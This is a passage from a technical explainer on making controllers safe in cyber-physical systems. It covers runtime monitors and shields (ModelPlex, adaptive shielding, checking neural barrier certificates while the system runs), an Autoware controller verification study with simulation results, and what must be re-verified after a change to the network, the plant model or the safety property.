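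Mitsch and Platzer simulated both kinds of test on the water tank, with a check every two seconds. At 4 seconds the controller requested an inflow that could have made the tank overflow, and the guard drained the tank instead. At 12 seconds an unmodelled extra inflow began. The controller's actions still looked correct, so only the test of the plant model could detect the problem, which it did at 14 seconds. Draining the tank prevented an overflow, but only because the disturbance was small.

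The guarantee that remains after an alarm depends on how far the plant can deviate from the model. In the example with weak brakes, the car started 45 metres from the lorry, and about 35 metres remain when the alarm sounds. Stopping from 18.5 metres per second with those brakes takes 57 metres. The alarm is correct, but the car will hit the lorry at about 11 metres per second unless it can steer away. Bohrer and colleagues therefore promise only a best effort once the plant test fails.

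A stronger guarantee requires setting a limit on the deviation in advance. Mitsch and Platzer derive a third formula, the prediction monitor, which is true only if the system stays inside the invariant until the next check despite any deviation up to that limit. If the previous action passed this test and the deviation was within the limit, the system is still safe when the alarm sounds. For a lasting fault such as worn brakes, the fallback also needs a safety proof that assumes the weaker brakes.

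*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that ModelPlex monitors come with correctness proofs and test compliance with the whole model, not just the control action. This is a wider check than in Simplex, an older design that switches from an experimental controller to a reliable one. If no alarm sounds, the proof applies to the run so far, as observed at the moments of measurement, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will hold later.

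An engineer who doubts the brakes could also assume the worst and set b to 3, but the guard would require 67 metres at 20 metres per second, even on a dry road. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) avoid this by proving the envelope safe for any valid bounds on the unknown quantities. In one example, a train's actual acceleration is an unknown linear function of the commanded one. Measuring the acceleration as the train runs tightens the bounds, so the shield can allow more actions without a new proof. For the car, establishing that b is at least 4 would reduce the required distance from 67 metres to 50.

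The measurements are noisy, so the guarantee holds only with some probability. The method also needs an assumption about how the unknown quantity can change. The linear function in the train example is fixed, so a similar model of the car's brakes would not cover a road that gets wet after the measurements. For tracks of varying slope, Feng and colleagues assume a limit on how quickly the slope changes and loosen the bound as the train moves away from where it took the measurements.

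### Checking a neural certificate during operation

When the barrier certificate B is a trained network, proving the barrier condition over the whole state space can take too long. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that checks the condition only where the system could go next. At each step, the monitor calculates a region containing every state the system could reach within a fixed time. If the region includes an unsafe state, the monitor finds the nearby edge of the invariant and checks the barrier condition there. B is a ReLU network, so it is piecewise linear, and each check involves only linear inequalities. The monitor needs limits on the controller's outputs but no access to the controller.

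They tested this on a model of one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control step every 0.1 seconds. A conventional verifier had already tried to check four certificates over the whole state space:

| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Conventional verifier | Runs with a warning, looking 4 seconds ahead | Runs with a warning, looking 20 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
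| 2 × 8 | Valid, 50 seconds | 0 of 323 | 0 of 323 |
| 4 × 8 | Valid, 253 seconds | 0 of 323 | 0 of 323 |
| 8 × 16 | No answer after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 × 16 | Invalid, 6 seconds | 5 of 323 | 181 of 323 |

The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the control step. But the soundness theorem requires every check to finish in time, which an average doesn't show. A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite could go, though the satellite may not be heading there.

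The method gives a weaker guarantee than a proved envelope because it covers only its lookahead period and still depends on the plant model. It also doesn't provide a proved fallback. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a fail-safe may react too late when the system is near the edge of the invariant, which is also where the monitor has the most pieces to check.

### The Autoware study

Autoware is open-source software for self-driving vehicles. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, studied the controller that steers and accelerates the vehicle along a planned path. This controller is conventional, not a neural network, but the study shows how well a simplified proved model can fit a large existing program.

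The KeYmaera X model describes a vehicle approaching a target point on the path. Ishii proved that the vehicle stays within a narrow band leading to the target, and that its speed is in the right range whenever it is at the target. A second theorem establishes that suitable commands can bring the vehicle to the target. Neither theorem covers collisions with other vehicles.

Ishii then ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Tokyo's Shinjuku district in two simulators, a simple one and the more detailed AWSIM. A script divided the logs into more than 4,600 stretches, each ending at a target, and tested whether the model's conditions held throughout. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, the results were:

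| Outcome | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions held, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Conditions held, target missed | 0% | 0% |
| Conditions broken, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Conditions broken, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Starting conditions not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |

The second row was zero at all 42 combinations of tolerances that Ishii tried. The proof doesn't guarantee this, because it shows only that some allowed commands reach the target. The zeros are experimental evidence that Autoware's controller chooses suitable commands.

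The model's conditions did not cover about a sixth of the stretches in the simple simulator and almost a quarter in AWSIM. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres, the share in the first row fell to 64 per cent in the simple simulator and 44 per cent in AWSIM. The analysis also left out 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM that produced no logs because planning or control had failed. Ishii examined the logs after the runs, so nothing intervened when a condition was violated, and leaves using the checks to enforce safety for future work. A guard would need a fallback for the stretches the conditions do not cover, and stopping the vehicle each time would make it impractical as a taxi.

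### Guarding compared with proving in advance

A guard needs little computation before deployment because it doesn't analyse the network, whereas Teuber and colleagues' verifier took hours on some of the aircraft networks. But the guard has to run on trusted hardware for as long as the machine operates. It also needs numerical values for the state, such as the gap and the speed, even if the network drives from camera images alone.

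Performance depends on how often the guard intervenes. A network with a valid advance proof never triggers the guard as long as the plant and sensors behave as assumed, so adding a guard has almost no effect on performance and protects against installation errors. With an unproved network, the performance loss can still be small, as it was for Prebet and colleagues' first network in ordinary highway traffic. A cautious plant model or large sensor errors would make the guard intervene more often.

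Prebet and colleagues recommend advance proof for systems without an obvious fallback. A car can stop as a fallback, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. A vancomycin pump can always withhold a dose, which prevents an overdose but leaves the infection untreated. An envelope has to allow at least one action in every state of the invariant, or no network could comply with it. The difficulty is finding an allowed action quickly enough, especially when there are infinitely many possible actions. A network already proved to comply with the envelope has learned to choose an allowed one.

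The two methods also work well together. If a verifier finds that a network is unsafe only in certain regions, the guard can concentrate on those regions. Henzinger and colleagues mention earlier work on such "verification-guided shielding".

### What to redo after a change

A guard saves the most work when the network is retrained. The envelope's proof remains valid under both methods, but an advance proof also includes a check of the network itself, which must be repeated after retraining.

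| Change | With an advance proof | With a guard |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Repeat the network check and confirm that it covers the network as installed. | Repeat only the performance tests. |
| New value for a plant constant, within the proof's assumptions | Repeat the network check with the new value. | Put the new value into the formulas. |
| New plant equations | Prove the invariant and envelope again, then repeat the network check. | Prove the invariant, envelope and fallback again, then derive new formulas. |
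| More starting states | Check that the invariant contains them. | Do the same. |
| Stricter safety property | Check that the invariant excludes the new bad states. If it doesn't, find a new one and redo everything that depends on it. | Do the same. |

If a heavier load reduces the car's guaranteed braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, the theorem still applies because it holds for any positive braking rate b. At 20 metres per second, the invariant now requires 50 metres of stopping distance instead of 40, so somebody has to check that the starting states still satisfy it. If the brakes also respond late, the equations change and the old theorem no longer applies.

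Making a property stricter can invalidate the old invariant. If the car must now stay at least 2 metres from the lorry, the old invariant fails because it allows the car to stand 1 metre away. A language model could propose a new candidate by replacing d with d − 2.

These savings depend on knowing which version of each part the certificate covers. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping interface specifications under version control and updating them along with the model, the training data and the conditions of use. A guard's formulas need to be versioned and updated in the same way, since a formula with the old value of b would still run without an error message.
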